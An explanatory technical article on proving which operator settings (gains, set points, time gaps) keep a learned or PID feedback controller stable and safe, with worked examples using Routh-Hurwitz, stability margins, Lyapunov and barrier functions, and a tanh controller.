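# Verifying which operator settings are safe for a learned controller

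## What does an operator change, and what must be proved?

A feedback controller steers a physical system, called the plant, by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. The plant may be a car, a cooling tower or a chemical reactor. The controller computes each action from a measurement, and the plant's response affects the next measurement, so the two form a closed loop. Stability and safety are properties of the whole loop, because a controller whose individual actions all look reasonable can still push the plant into growing oscillations.

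Engineers have traditionally derived control rules from a model of the plant. A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that is trained on data or by simulated trial and error (reinforcement learning) and then stays fixed in use. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) describe work at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, on such networks for regulating cooling towers and steering particle beams. They add that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard, does not yet consider neural networks for safety functions.

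Plant operators can normally adjust some quantities, such as a target value, a gain, a limit or the relative weight of two goals. These settings, written θ, are distinct from the network's trained weights, which stay fixed after deployment. Training may have covered only some of the values that the control panel offers, so operators need to know which values of θ keep the closed loop stable and safe, preferably before trying them.

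Adaptive cruise control is a familiar case. The commercial system that Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, drove on the road had two driver settings: a desired speed, and a following setting with a minimum, a maximum and several steps between. They modelled the car behind a leader with two equations,

ds/dt = Δv,  dv/dt = k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂Δv.

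Here s is the space between the bumpers, v the follower's speed, Δv the leader's speed minus the follower's, and η the space left at standstill. The gains k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the follower reacts to an error in spacing and to a difference in speed. The driver's following setting changes τ, the time gap in seconds. This model is a useful first example because it contains no neural network, so everything in it can be worked out by hand.

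In general, the plant obeys ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state (all the quantities that determine what happens next), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the action. A policy π with settings θ computes u = π(x, θ), so the closed loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x, θ)).

### Four kinds of override

In an override, an operator replaces a setting or the policy's action with their own value. What a proof must cover depends on which of four places in the control loop the override enters.

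Some settings, such as a target temperature, an operating mode or a weight between comfort and energy use, can enter the network as inputs alongside the measurements. In a standard cruise-control benchmark, the set speed and time gap are inputs of this kind, though both are held constant. Overriding such a setting changes the action at every state, through all the layers of the network, and usually moves the resting point of the loop as well. No simple formula links a change in θ to the change in u. Two neighbouring targets may produce nearly the same behaviour or noticeably different behaviour, depending on what the network learned in that part of the input space.

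Other settings act outside the network, on its output. The loop becomes ẋ = f(x, θ·π(x)) for a gain and ẋ = f(x, π(x) + θ) for an offset. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification benchmark with both forms, in which a cart on a spring is controlled by subtracting 10 from the network's output in one version and multiplying the output by 11 in another. The benchmark keeps these numbers constant, but they correspond to the θ that an operator would adjust. A gain leaves the resting point in place if the policy's output there is zero, whereas an offset generally moves it.

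For gains of this sort control theory already has a measure, the gain margin, which is the factor by which the loop gain can change before stability fails. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train networks with a certified disk margin, a stricter version that allows gain and timing (phase) to vary together. From the size α and skew σ of the disk they obtain a range of safe gains,

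γ_min = (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)),  γ_max = (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ)).

With σ = 0 and α = 2/3, the range runs from one half to two. The result holds for a linear plant model and extends to some nonlinear ones. Designers normally keep such a margin to allow for errors in the plant model, and an operator who doubles the gain uses up all the margin for increases.

An output limit also belongs outside the network, but while it is active, the action no longer responds to the state, so the loop has no feedback. Lowering the maximum braking force also makes some previously recoverable situations unrecoverable.

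In a third arrangement, the policy chooses the gains of a simpler controller, which computes the action, and the operator overrides those gains. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) covers a learned "meta-controller" of this type for mechanical systems such as robot arms. Its stability theorem requires the chosen parameters to stay inside an admissible set that depends on the current state, and it assumes a bound on how fast they change. Training can teach the network to stay inside the set, or a projection step at runtime can move each choice to an admissible one. Gains entered by an operator bypass the network, so its training does not keep them inside the set. The projection step still helps if it runs after the operator's entry.

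Finally, the operator may replace the action itself, as when a driver brakes or a plant engineer sets a valve to 40 percent. The equation becomes ẋ = f(x, ū), where ū is the operator's action, and proofs about the policy π no longer apply. A proof can still cover the human if it allows for every action the human might take. Sasaki and colleagues include an aircraft example in which a network issues climb and descent advice every second and a pilot carries it out. When the advice is "clear of conflict", the pilot in the model may choose a vertical acceleration of −g/8, zero or g/8, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a safety proof has to hold for each choice.

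### Stability and the functions that prove it

Fink and colleagues distinguish properties of the network alone from properties of the feedback loop. A property of the network alone, such as "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set", can be proved without a model of the plant. Proving stability or safety over time requires a plant model because each action changes the next input.

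Let φ(t, x₀) be the state at time t when the loop starts at x₀, and let x* be the target state. The target is stable if the state stays close to it whenever it starts close enough: for every distance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀ − x*‖ ≤ δ implies ‖φ(t, x₀) − x*‖ ≤ ε for all t ≥ 0. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, φ(t, x₀) → x* as t → ∞ for all x₀ close enough to x*. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the state converges to x*. For a nonlinear loop, this region may be small and may change shape with θ.

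Nobody can check convergence by following infinitely many trajectories. The usual way round this is a Lyapunov function V, a kind of artificial energy, with

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for x ≠ x*,  dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x, θ)) < 0 for x ≠ x*.

Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give the intuition that a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. For the speed goal in cruise control, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use the function V = (v_f − v_d)², where v_f is the car's speed and v_d is the speed the driver has chosen. V falls as long as the car slows down when it is too fast and speeds up when it is too slow. Because V depends on v_d, a new set speed requires a new function, and a proof for one speed does not automatically carry over to another.

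The third condition is not enough if V decreases only within some box of states, because a trajectory may leave the box, where the decrease is no longer guaranteed. The proof therefore also needs an invariant set S, which the loop never leaves once it starts there: x₀ ∈ S implies φ(t, x₀) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, obtain such a set for discrete-time systems. They take the part of the box where V is below a level ρ, then check that the next state from every point in that part is still in the box and has a smaller V. If the check passes, that part is guaranteed to lie within the region of attraction, though it often doesn't cover the whole region.

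### Safety, and why stability does not supply it

Safety means that no trajectory starting in a stated set X₀ ever enters the set X_u of unsafe states, i.e. φ(t, x₀) ∉ X_u for all x₀ ∈ X₀ and t ≥ 0. Finding an invariant set that contains X₀ and does not intersect X_u proves safety.

A barrier function h describes such a set by its sign, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside and h(x) < 0 outside, and satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) for some α > 0.

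h may fall while the loop is well inside the set, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero. On the boundary h may not fall at all, so the loop cannot cross it. For the following gap, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ_d·v_f, where D is the distance to the leader, τ_d is the required time gap and v_f is the follower's speed. With τ_d = 1.8 seconds and v_f = 22 metres per second, the boundary is at D = 39.6 metres.

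Suppose the car is exactly there and the leader is doing 10 metres per second. The distance shrinks by 12 metres every second, and keeping dh/dt ≥ 0 requires a deceleration of 12/1.8, or about 6.7 metres per second squared. This is two thirds of g, close to an emergency stop. In simulations by Ames and colleagues, a controller without force limits exceeded typical comfort bounds on acceleration. They replaced h with a function whose safe set contains only the states from which the permitted braking is enough. The safe set shrank because braking was limited, even though the driver's time gap stayed the same.

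A reachable set offers a more direct route. It contains every state that the loop can reach from X₀ within a time T:

R_T(X₀) = {φ(t, x₀) : x₀ ∈ X₀, 0 ≤ t ≤ T}.

If R_T(X₀) and X_u have no point in common, the loop is safe up to time T. For nonlinear plants with neural controllers, R_T(X₀) generally cannot be computed exactly, so verification tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap X_u, this proves the loop safe up to time T. If it does overlap, the loop may be unsafe, or the estimate may be too loose.

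A controller can easily be stable without being safe, or the reverse. Fink and colleagues give two requirements for a heating process: the temperature should settle around 30°C, and it must never exceed 60°C. A loop that rises to 65°C before settling at 30°C is stable but unsafe, while one that swings between 20°C and 40°C forever is safe but never settles. The two goals can also conflict, as in the cruise control simulations by Ames and colleagues, where a car with a set speed of 22 metres per second comes up behind a slower leader. The car can't both keep its distance and reach its set speed, so the controller gives up the set speed.

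A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. If the Lyapunov conditions hold on a set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies wholly inside the region examined, the set is invariant because V never rises. The system is then safe if one such set contains all of X₀ and none of X_u. A barrier function does not in turn prove stability, because the state can stay inside a set forever without settling.

### The safe region of settings

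Let Θ be the set of values that the operator can select, and let P(θ, x₀) stand for the property at issue when the loop runs with setting θ from state x₀. The safe region of settings is

Θ_safe = {θ ∈ Θ : P(θ, x₀) holds for every x₀ ∈ X₀}.

Computer scientists have long solved problems of this form for simpler systems. *A rewriting-logic-with-SMT-based formal analysis and parameter synthesis framework* (2024) works with time Petri nets, diagrams that model events and their timing. Its "safety synthesis problem" is to find the parameter values at which bad states are unreachable. The algorithm searches for a reachable bad state, records the parameter values that allow it, excludes them and repeats the search until it finds no more bad states. In one example, a delay may lie anywhere between 30 and 70, and the search finds no bad state once the delay exceeds 48. *Parametric Systems* (2019)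 derives the weakest parameter constraints that guarantee safety, and therefore the largest safe region, for certain systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. With learned policies, one usually has to accept a certified subset of Θ_safe, so a setting outside that subset may still be safe.

In Gunter and colleagues' car-following model, the safe values of the time gap τ depend on the choice of P. Behind a leader at constant speed, a single follower settles into its gap for every positive τ, as long as both gains are positive. String stability in a row of ten cars means that a disturbance, such as one brief braking, shrinks as it passes from car to car. Their condition for this simplifies to k₁τ² + 2k₂τ > 2. With both gains at 0.5, τ must exceed √5 − 1, or about 1.24 seconds. In their simulations, the disturbance grows along the line at 0.75 seconds and dies out at 3.2 seconds.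 A gap of one second is therefore safe if P only requires a single follower to settle, but not if P requires string stability.

The definition involves three further choices that are easy to overlook, the first of which is X₀, the set of starting states. Adding states to X₀ can shrink Θ_safe but never enlarge it, and if X₀ contains even one state from which no permitted braking avoids a collision, Θ_safe is empty. Smaller starting sets are therefore easier to verify. In one specification of the cart-and-spring benchmark, the starting box is 0.1 wide in each of its four quantities and the guarantee covers 20 seconds.

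The proof also depends on the plant model. P refers to the equations, and the real plant may differ from them. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) assesses a set of production cars using models fitted to road data, and in the worst single test the fitted model missed the true spacing by 9.5 metres. The proof can cover some of this error if we add a disturbance w to the equations and require P to hold for every w within stated bounds. Widening the bounds makes the claim more credible but shrinks the safe region.

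Lastly, the definition assumes that θ stays constant for the whole period the analysis covers. But operators change settings, and a proof for each constant value does not cover the moment of change.

### One setting, a range, and a range that someone has tested

A claim that a controller is "safe between 1 and 3 seconds" can rest on very different evidence. The narrowest proof covers a single choice of parameter values. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses reachable sets to prove that one given list of parameter values meets a timed specification from every starting state in a set. Such a proof may have slack, in which case nearby values also work, but someone must compute the slack to know how near they have to be.

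To verify a range of settings, one must prove that the inequality holds for every combination of state and setting. One way is to treat θ as an additional input, which adds dimensions for the settings to the box being checked. Software like that described by Li and colleagues then returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or unknown. "Unknown" means that the tool reached its time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample. An operator cannot treat that result as evidence of danger or as permission to use the settings.

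Testing covers only finitely many settings, starting states and moments. If the simulation is accurate, one bad run shows that a range of settings is not safe throughout. However many runs succeed, an untried combination could still fail. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the developers of the verification tool CORA use random simulations to look for a violation, then confirm the violating run by reachability analysis, because simulations alone are not sound.

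Road tests may cover only a small part of a setting's range, as those of cruise control show. Gunter and colleagues ran 18 tests, all at either the closest or the furthest following setting, and fitted a separate model to each of the two settings. Both models were string unstable. In the later study of production cars, every vehicle was also string unstable at both ends of its range. If the gains were the same at every setting, the inequality above would show that all the settings in between are string unstable too, since a gap that fails rules out all shorter ones. But the gains may differ between settings, and neither study tested the intermediate ones.

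## How are safe settings found for simple linear controllers?

Engineers can compute the safe region exactly when the plant is linear, the settings are a few constant gains, and the property they want is stability. Most of this work concerns the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the most common kind in industry. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) cite a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used PID.

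A PID controller computes its action from the error e, the target value minus the measured one:

u = kP·e + kI·∫e dt + kD·de/dt.

The settings θ are the gains kP, kI and kD. The proportional term responds to the present error e. On its own, it usually leaves a steady offset, because a room that needs constant heating gets none once e reaches zero. Operators used to remove the offset by adding a constant to the action by hand. Bernhardsson and Åström present the integral term in *Control System Design* as an automatic version of that adjustment. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes and can damp oscillations. A controller without the derivative term is called a PI controller.

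### The Routh-Hurwitz test and a worked example

Control engineers describe a linear plant by its transfer function, a ratio of polynomials N(s)/D(s) in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. Connecting the plant to a PID controller gives the closed loop's characteristic polynomial,

sD(s) + (kI + kP·s + kD·s²)N(s).

Each root r of this polynomial contributes a term proportional to e^(rt) to the loop's motion. The term decays if the real part of r is negative and grows if it is positive, so the loop is stable exactly when every root has a negative real part.

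The Routh-Hurwitz test, which dates from the nineteenth century, determines whether a linear system is stable without finding the roots of its characteristic polynomial. For a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c, one computes the column 1, a, (ab − c)/a, c. The number of sign changes down the column equals the number of roots with positive real part. The system is therefore stable exactly when a > 0, c > 0 and ab > c.

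Take the plant 1/((s+1)(s+2)), which behaves like two slow stages in series, with time measured in seconds. Here N = 1 and D = s² + 3s + 2, so PI control gives the polynomial

s³ + 3s² + (2 + kP)s + kI.

The test requires kI > 0 and 3(2 + kP) > kI. The safe region of settings is therefore

0 < kI < 6 + 3kP.

At kP = 1 the limit on kI is 9. The setting (kP, kI) = (1, 8) gives the column 1, 3, 1/3, 8, with no sign change, so the loop is stable. At (1, 10) the column is 1, 3, −1/3, 10. The two sign changes mean that two roots have positive real part, so the loop is unstable.

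For kP = 1 we can check this directly, because the polynomial equals (s + 1)³ + kI − 1. At kI = 8 the roots are −2.91 and a pair with real part −0.044, so the amplitude of an oscillation halves about every 16 seconds. At kI = 10 the pair's real part is +0.040, and the amplitude doubles about every 17 seconds. An operator who raised kI from 8 to 10 would see the loop oscillate at nearly the same frequency, and might need a minute or more to notice the oscillations were growing.

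Suppose the control panel allows any kP from 0 to 2 and any kI from 1 to 5. The inequality is hardest to meet at the corner (0, 5), where kP is smallest and kI is largest, and it holds there because 5 < 6. Since kI is also positive everywhere in the box, every setting in it is stable. Raising the upper limit of kI to 8 would add unstable settings such as (0, 8), even though (1, 8) and (2, 8) are stable.

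Many panels instead have settings for a gain k and an integral time Tᵢ, where kP = k and kI = k/Tᵢ. For positive k, the loop is stable when Tᵢ > k/(6 + 3k). The right-hand side is always less than 1/3, so this model is stable at every positive gain if the integral time is at least a third of a second.

### Computing every stabilising set of gains

With three gains and a higher-order plant, the Routh-Hurwitz inequalities contain long products of the gains and are awkward to solve. *Real and Complex Stabilization*, by Ho, Silva and colleagues, describes an algorithm that reduces most of the work to linear inequalities. At a point s = jω on the imaginary axis, the characteristic polynomial has a real part p(ω) and an imaginary part q(ω). By the classical Hermite-Biehler theorem, a polynomial is stable only if the zeros of p and q alternate. The generalised theorem also covers unstable polynomials.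 It uses the signs of p at the zeros of q to give the number of roots to the left of the imaginary axis minus the number to the right.

All three gains normally appear in both p and q. Ho and colleagues multiply the polynomial by N(−s), so that kP appears only in q, and kI and kD appear only in p. Once kP is fixed, the zeros of q can be computed, and each sign required of p at those zeros gives a linear inequality in kI and kD.

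The example plant shows how this works. Since N = 1, the multiplication changes nothing, and

p(ω) = kI − (3 + kD)ω²,  q(ω) = ω(2 + kP − ω²).

For kP > −2 the non-negative zeros of q are 0 and √(2 + kP). Stability requires p to be positive at the first zero and negative at the second, which means

0 < kI < (2 + kP)(3 + kD).

Setting kD = 0 gives back the PI result. For a larger plant, several sign patterns may satisfy the theorem. The algorithm solves the inequalities for each pattern, then repeats the calculation over a grid of kP values. For each fixed kP, the inequalities are linear, so the solutions for each pattern form a convex region, i.e. one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The stable gains in the (kI, kD) plane therefore form one or more convex polygons, some of them unbounded.

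For a fixed kP, the stable values of kI and kD can form several separate polygons. Ho and colleagues give the example of a sixth-order plant that PID control can stabilise only if kP lies between −24.75 and 1. At kP = −18 there are 64 possible sign patterns, of which five satisfy the theorem and only two have solutions. With kD also fixed at −5, their inequalities imply that the loop is stable for kI between −13.8 and −11.9 and between −6.0 and 0, but unstable in the gap. An engineer who tested kI = −13 and kI = −1 would find both stable, but could not tell from those tests which values in between are stable.

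D-decomposition is another way to find the same polygons. Hohenbichler and Abel, in *Calculating All KP Admitting Stability of a PID Control Loop*, explain that roots move continuously as the gains change, so a stable loop can become unstable only when a root crosses the imaginary axis at zero, crosses it as one of a conjugate pair, or passes through infinity. Each case gives an equation for the gains, and these equations divide the space of gains into regions where the number of unstable roots is constant. Testing one point therefore shows whether its whole region is stable. In the PI example, substituting s = jω gives kI = 3ω² and ω² = 2 + kP, and eliminating ω gives the boundary kI = 6 + 3kP.

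For a fixed kP, all the stability boundaries in the (kI, kD) plane are straight lines. Choosing which values of kP to examine is harder. The stable polygon can shrink to a single point at some kP and grow again beyond it, and a grid of kP values may miss that value. Hohenbichler and Abel's algorithm finds such values without a grid, although they acknowledge that it does not work for every plant.

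The full set of stable settings can be non-convex even when its slices are convex. In the example with all three gains, the settings (kP, kI, kD) = (0, 5, 0) and (4, 41, 4) are both stable because kI is below its limit in each (5 < 6 and 41 < 42). Halfway between them, at (2, 23, 2), the limit on kI is 20, so the loop is unstable. The (kP, kI) region is convex for this plant, but *Computation of Stabilizing PI and PID Controllers using the Stability Boundary Locus* (Tan, Kaya and colleagues) gives an example in which it is not. Settings between two stable ones can therefore be unstable, even for a linear plant with a PI controller.

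Tremba (2026), in *Re-opening PID Controller Stability Domain in 3D via Ruled Surface by D-partition*, describes the boundary of the full three-dimensional set without stacking slices. Each frequency ω determines one value of kP and one straight line in the (kD, kI) plane at that height. As ω rises, the line changes height and steepens, sweeping out a ruled surface. The boundary of the stable set consists of pieces of this surface and of one or two planes. In the example, the line for frequency ω is kI = ω²(3 + kD) at height kP = ω² − 2. At ω = 1 it has slope 1 and lies at kP = −1, and at ω = 2 it has slope 4 and lies at kP = 2. The swept surface is kI = (2 + kP)(3 + kD), as before, and the rest of the boundary lies in the plane kI = 0.

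Tremba concedes that the characterisation itself is not very new, but it yields an explicit formula for the distance from a given setting to the nearest unstable one. For the setting (1, 8, 0), with u = ω², the distance r to the surface satisfies

r² = min over u > 0 of (u − 3)² + (3u − 8)²/(u² + 1),

which gives r ≈ 0.24. For (1, 3, 0) the distance is about 1.67. An operator could change the gains in any combination by less than this and still have a stable loop. The measure does treat one unit of kP, kI and kD as equally large, which may not suit the way a particular panel scales them.

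### Gain and phase margins

Engineers usually use the gain margin, described earlier, and the phase margin to measure how much error in the plant model the loop can tolerate, because distance in the space of gains does not show this. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal keeps its size after one trip round the loop. Dividing the phase margin in radians by that frequency gives the extra time delay that brings the loop to the edge of instability.

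Multiplying the example plant by K multiplies both gains in the characteristic polynomial by K, so stability requires K·kI < 6 + 3K·kP. At (kP, kI) = (1, 8), this means K < 1.2. The table gives the results for three stable settings, two of them from the box that passed the Routh-Hurwitz test.

| Setting (kP, kI) | Upper gain margin | Phase margin | Delay at the edge of instability |
|---|---|---|---|
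| (1, 3) | unlimited | 37° | 0.64 s |
| (0, 5) | 1.2 | 5.0° | 0.07 s |
| (1, 8) | 1.2 | 3.6° | 0.04 s |

Every setting in the box is stable, but at the corner (0, 5) a sensor delay of less than a tenth of a second would destabilise the loop. A more cautious definition of the safe region would also require some margin. Requiring an upper gain margin of at least 2 lowers the limit on kI from 6 + 3kP to 3 + 3kP, so with kP between 0 and 2 the panel could offer kI only up to just under 3.

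Kim and Kim, in *The Complete Set of PID Controllers with Guaranteed Gain and Phase Margins*, compute the regions of PID settings that meet specified margins. Both margins are zero on the boundary of the stable set. For each kP, they take the polygon of stable (kI, kD) pairs and remove every pair that a gain change or phase lag within the specified margins would bring to the edge of instability. Their example is a fifth-order plant with a one-second delay, for which they require a gain margin of 2 and an upper phase margin of 60°. The slices they plot run from kP = −7.83 to 3.56 for stability alone, and from −3.13 to 2.22 with both margins.

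Linear-quadratic regulators have built-in stability margins. Such a regulator measures the whole state x and applies u = −Kx, with the gain matrix K chosen to minimise ∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu)dt, a weighted sum of deviation and effort. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, the loop stays stable if its gain falls to half its designed value or rises without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60°, provided the integral contains no term that multiplies state by action.

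With a single input, the gain and phase margins can be derived geometrically. Let L(jω) be the complex factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies an oscillation of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability when L(jω) = −1 at some frequency. Minimising the quadratic cost guarantees |1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1, so L never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. Multiplying the gain by K moves the critical point to −1/K, which stays inside that disc for every K above one half, so the loop stays stable. The edge of the disc meets the unit circle 60° away from −1 on either side, so the phase margin is at least 60°.

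In practice, sensors rarely measure the whole state, so engineers usually use a Kalman filter to estimate it from noisy measurements. The combination of regulator and filter is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins, even though the regulator alone does.

His counterexample is an unstable plant with two states and one measurement. Let m be the actual input gain divided by the gain that the filter assumes, q the weight on the state in the cost, and σ the intensity of the noise that drives the plant. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), stability requires

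1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Setting q = σ = 60 gives d = f = 10, and the loop goes unstable once the gain rises 1 percent above its nominal value. Larger weights can make this margin arbitrarily small. Even in the most favourable limit, with q and σ near zero, the gain can rise by only 6.25 percent or fall by only 12.5 percent before the loop goes unstable. Other LQG designs have good margins, and designers can sometimes recover most of the regulator's margins by assuming stronger noise at the plant's input. But Doyle concluded that designers have to test each design, so an operator can't assume that even a small turn of an optimal controller's gain knob is safe.

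### One Lyapunov function for a whole range of settings

The methods so far trace the boundary of the safe region, which becomes difficult with many settings. A Lyapunov function can certify a whole range of settings using checks at the corners of that range. Suppose the closed loop is ẋ = A(θ)x, where θ contains the settings and the matrix A is affine in θ. This means that A is a constant matrix plus a sum of terms, one for each setting, in which the setting multiplies a fixed matrix. Suppose also that the range of settings is a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces such as a box, with corners θ₁, …, θₙ.

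Now take a quadratic function V(x) = xᵀPx that is positive for every x ≠ 0. Along the loop's motion,

dV/dt = xᵀ(A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ))x.

Suppose that the same P makes this negative, for every x ≠ 0, at each corner. Any θ in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, θ = Σαⱼθⱼ with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σαⱼ = 1. Because A is affine, A(θ) = ΣαⱼA(θⱼ), and so

A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ) = Σαⱼ(A(θⱼ)ᵀP + PA(θⱼ)).

The right-hand side is an average of matrices that all make dV/dt negative, so V also decreases at θ. Peet (2023) gives this proof in *LMI Methods in Optimal and Robust Control* and notes that a box of k settings needs 2ᵏ checks. A computer can search for P efficiently because the conditions are linear in the entries of P.

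For the PI loop with a constant target, let x₁ be the integral of the error, measured from its resting value, x₂ the error and x₃ its rate of change. The function

V = 9x₁² + 17x₂² + 2x₃² + 12x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + 8x₂x₃

decreases at all four corners of the box with kP from 0.5 to 1.5 and kI from 1 to 2. At the corner (0.5, 1), for instance,

dV/dt = −(2x₁² + 8x₂² + 4x₃² − 5x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃),

which is negative except at x = 0. Four such checks therefore prove stability for every setting in this smaller box.

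No single quadratic function does the same for the original box, even though the Routh-Hurwitz test showed that every setting in it is stable. Let A₁ and A₂ be the loop matrices at (0, 1) and (0, 5). If one P worked for both, it would also work for A₂⁻¹, and hence for A₁ + cA₂⁻¹ with any c > 0. That matrix would then be stable, and therefore invertible, but its determinant is zero at c ≈ 0.43, so no common P exists. Finding a common P is thus sufficient but not necessary for every setting to be stable, so a failed search does not show that any setting is unsafe.

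Checking that each corner is stable, without requiring a common P, does not guarantee that the settings between the corners are stable. For example, the PID settings (0, 5, 0) and (4, 41, 4) each have their own Lyapunov function, but the setting halfway between them is unstable, even though the loop matrix is affine in all three gains.

The number of corners also grows quickly. Ten settings give 1,024 corners, which is manageable. But if every entry of an n × n matrix can vary independently, there are 2 to the power n². *A new vertex result for robustness problems* (2007) reduces this to 2 to the power 2n, which for n = 5 is a drop from about 34 million to 1,024. The count is still exponential, as expected for an NP-hard problem, meaning one that no known algorithm solves quickly in every large case.

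### Where the assumptions fail

All these results assume a linear plant model. Real plants are approximately linear near one operating point, and their response often changes with load, temperature or wear. If the example plant responded 25 percent more strongly at high load, the setting (1, 8) would become unstable, because its gain margin is only 20 percent. Delay also affects which settings are stable. For a first-order plant with a delay, Ho and colleagues give the exact range of kP values for which some choice of the other two gains stabilises the loop. If the plant has unit gain and a time constant of one second, the upper limit of this range is about 18.7 with a delay of 0.1 seconds and about 2.4 with a delay of one second. A region computed for the shorter delay would contain many settings that are unstable under the longer one.

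A proof that treats each setting separately also requires the gains to stay constant, but they change when an operator retunes the loop or a learned policy chooses the PID gains as it runs.

Finally, the formulas assume that the actuator can deliver whatever action the controller computes. Valves and motors have limits, and when one reaches its limit, the integral term keeps accumulating error even though the actuator can do no more to correct it. Calerga's teaching module *PID Windup* describes the result as a long period at the limit followed by large overshoots.

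In the example, holding the output at 1 takes a steady action of 2. If the actuator is limited to 1.5, the output settles at 0.75, and the remaining error of 0.25 adds 15 to the integral every minute. Suppose the operator lowers the target to 0.5 after one minute. The error becomes −0.25 and the integral starts to fall. But at (kP, kI) = (1, 3), a setting that comfortably passes the Routh-Hurwitz test, the actuator stays at its limit for about another minute before the output begins to fall.

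If the plant is unstable by itself, a limit on the control action can make some starting states unrecoverable at any gain. For example, if ẋ = x + u and u = −kx, every k > 1 brings the state back to zero from any starting point when u is unlimited. If u cannot exceed 1 in size, a state that starts above 1 grows for every k, because even the full corrective action is too weak. A claim about which gains are safe must therefore also specify the starting states it covers, which is unnecessary for a linear system without limits.

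## Why do those results not carry over to learned policies?

The exact results for linear controllers apply only when the action is linear in the measurements and the gains enter the equations in a known, simple way. A neural network generally meets neither condition. A loop with one state and one neuron is enough to show the consequences.

Take the plant x⁺ = x + 0.5(x + u), where x⁺ is the state one time step after x. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by half at every step. Let the policy be −2 tanh x, as a stand-in for a small network, and let the operator's gain θ multiply its output. The closed loop is then

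x⁺ = x + 0.5(x − 2θ tanh x) = 1.5x − θ tanh x.

Many networks use tanh as the function inside each neuron. tanh(x) is close to x when x is near 0, and levels off at 1 for large positive x and at −1 for large negative x.

### Stable near the target, unstable further out

Near zero, tanh x ≈ x, so the linearised loop is x⁺ = (1.5 − θ)x. This discrete-time loop is stable if 1.5 − θ lies between −1 and 1, so the linear test accepts every gain with 0.5 < θ < 2.5.

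Now suppose the operator needs convergence from every starting state with |x| ≤ 1. For x ≠ 0, dividing the equation by x gives

x⁺/x = 1.5 − θ·(tanh x)/x.

If this ratio stays strictly between −1 and 1, the state gets closer to zero at every step and converges. The quantity (tanh x)/x is close to 1 near zero and falls to tanh 1 ≈ 0.762 at x = ±1. The ratio is therefore largest at the edge of the starting range, where it equals 1.5 − 0.762θ and is below 1 only if θ > 0.5/0.762 ≈ 0.657. It is smallest near zero, where it approaches 1.5 − θ and stays above −1 if θ ≤ 2.5.

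When θ is at or below 0.657, a state at x = 1 gets no closer to zero, and when θ is above 2.5, the loop pushes states near zero away from it. The safe region is therefore exactly 0.657 < θ ≤ 2.5, with the lower limit rounded. At θ = 2.5 the linear test is inconclusive, but the state still converges to zero, increasingly slowly.

A gain of θ = 0.6 passes the linear test with a factor of 0.9. From x = 0.7, the state moves to 0.687 and eventually converges. From x = 0.9, it moves to 0.920, 0.945, 0.975 and 1.012, then grows without limit. The loop has two other equilibria at about ±0.79, where 0.5x = 0.6 tanh x. Both are unstable, and they bound the region of attraction.

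The cause resembles the actuator limit in the linear case. The policy's output never exceeds 2θ in size, while the plant's drift grows with x. For a starting range |x| ≤ R, the same calculation gives a lower limit on θ of R/(2 tanh R).

| Largest starting distance R | Safe gains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 < θ ≤ 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.541 < θ ≤ 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.657 < θ ≤ 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.037 < θ ≤ 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.507 < θ ≤ 2.5 |
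| 5 | none |

The linear test gives the same answer for every row, because it contains no information about the starting range.

### Sector bounds and the circle criterion

The proof above is an example of a sector argument. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αν and βν, or

(φ(ν) − αν)(βν − φ(ν)) ≥ 0.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) note in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] everywhere, and in the narrower sector [tanh(v)/v, 1] for inputs between −v and v. With v = 1 the narrower sector is [0.762, 1]. The nonlinear policy then acts like a linear one whose gain varies with the state but stays between those two values.

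This local sector is valid only while |x| ≤ 1. The ratio test also shows that |x| shrinks, so the state never leaves this range and the argument is not circular. With the global sector [0, 1], the effective gain could be close to zero, and the proof would fail for every θ.

The circle criterion, a classical result of control theory, extends this reasoning to linear plants with any number of states. For a nonlinear function in a sector with positive limits [a, b], the criterion replaces the critical point −1/K used for gain margins with a disc whose diameter runs from −1/a to −1/b. The loop is stable if the plant's frequency curve stays outside the disc and circles it anticlockwise once for each unstable mode of the plant.

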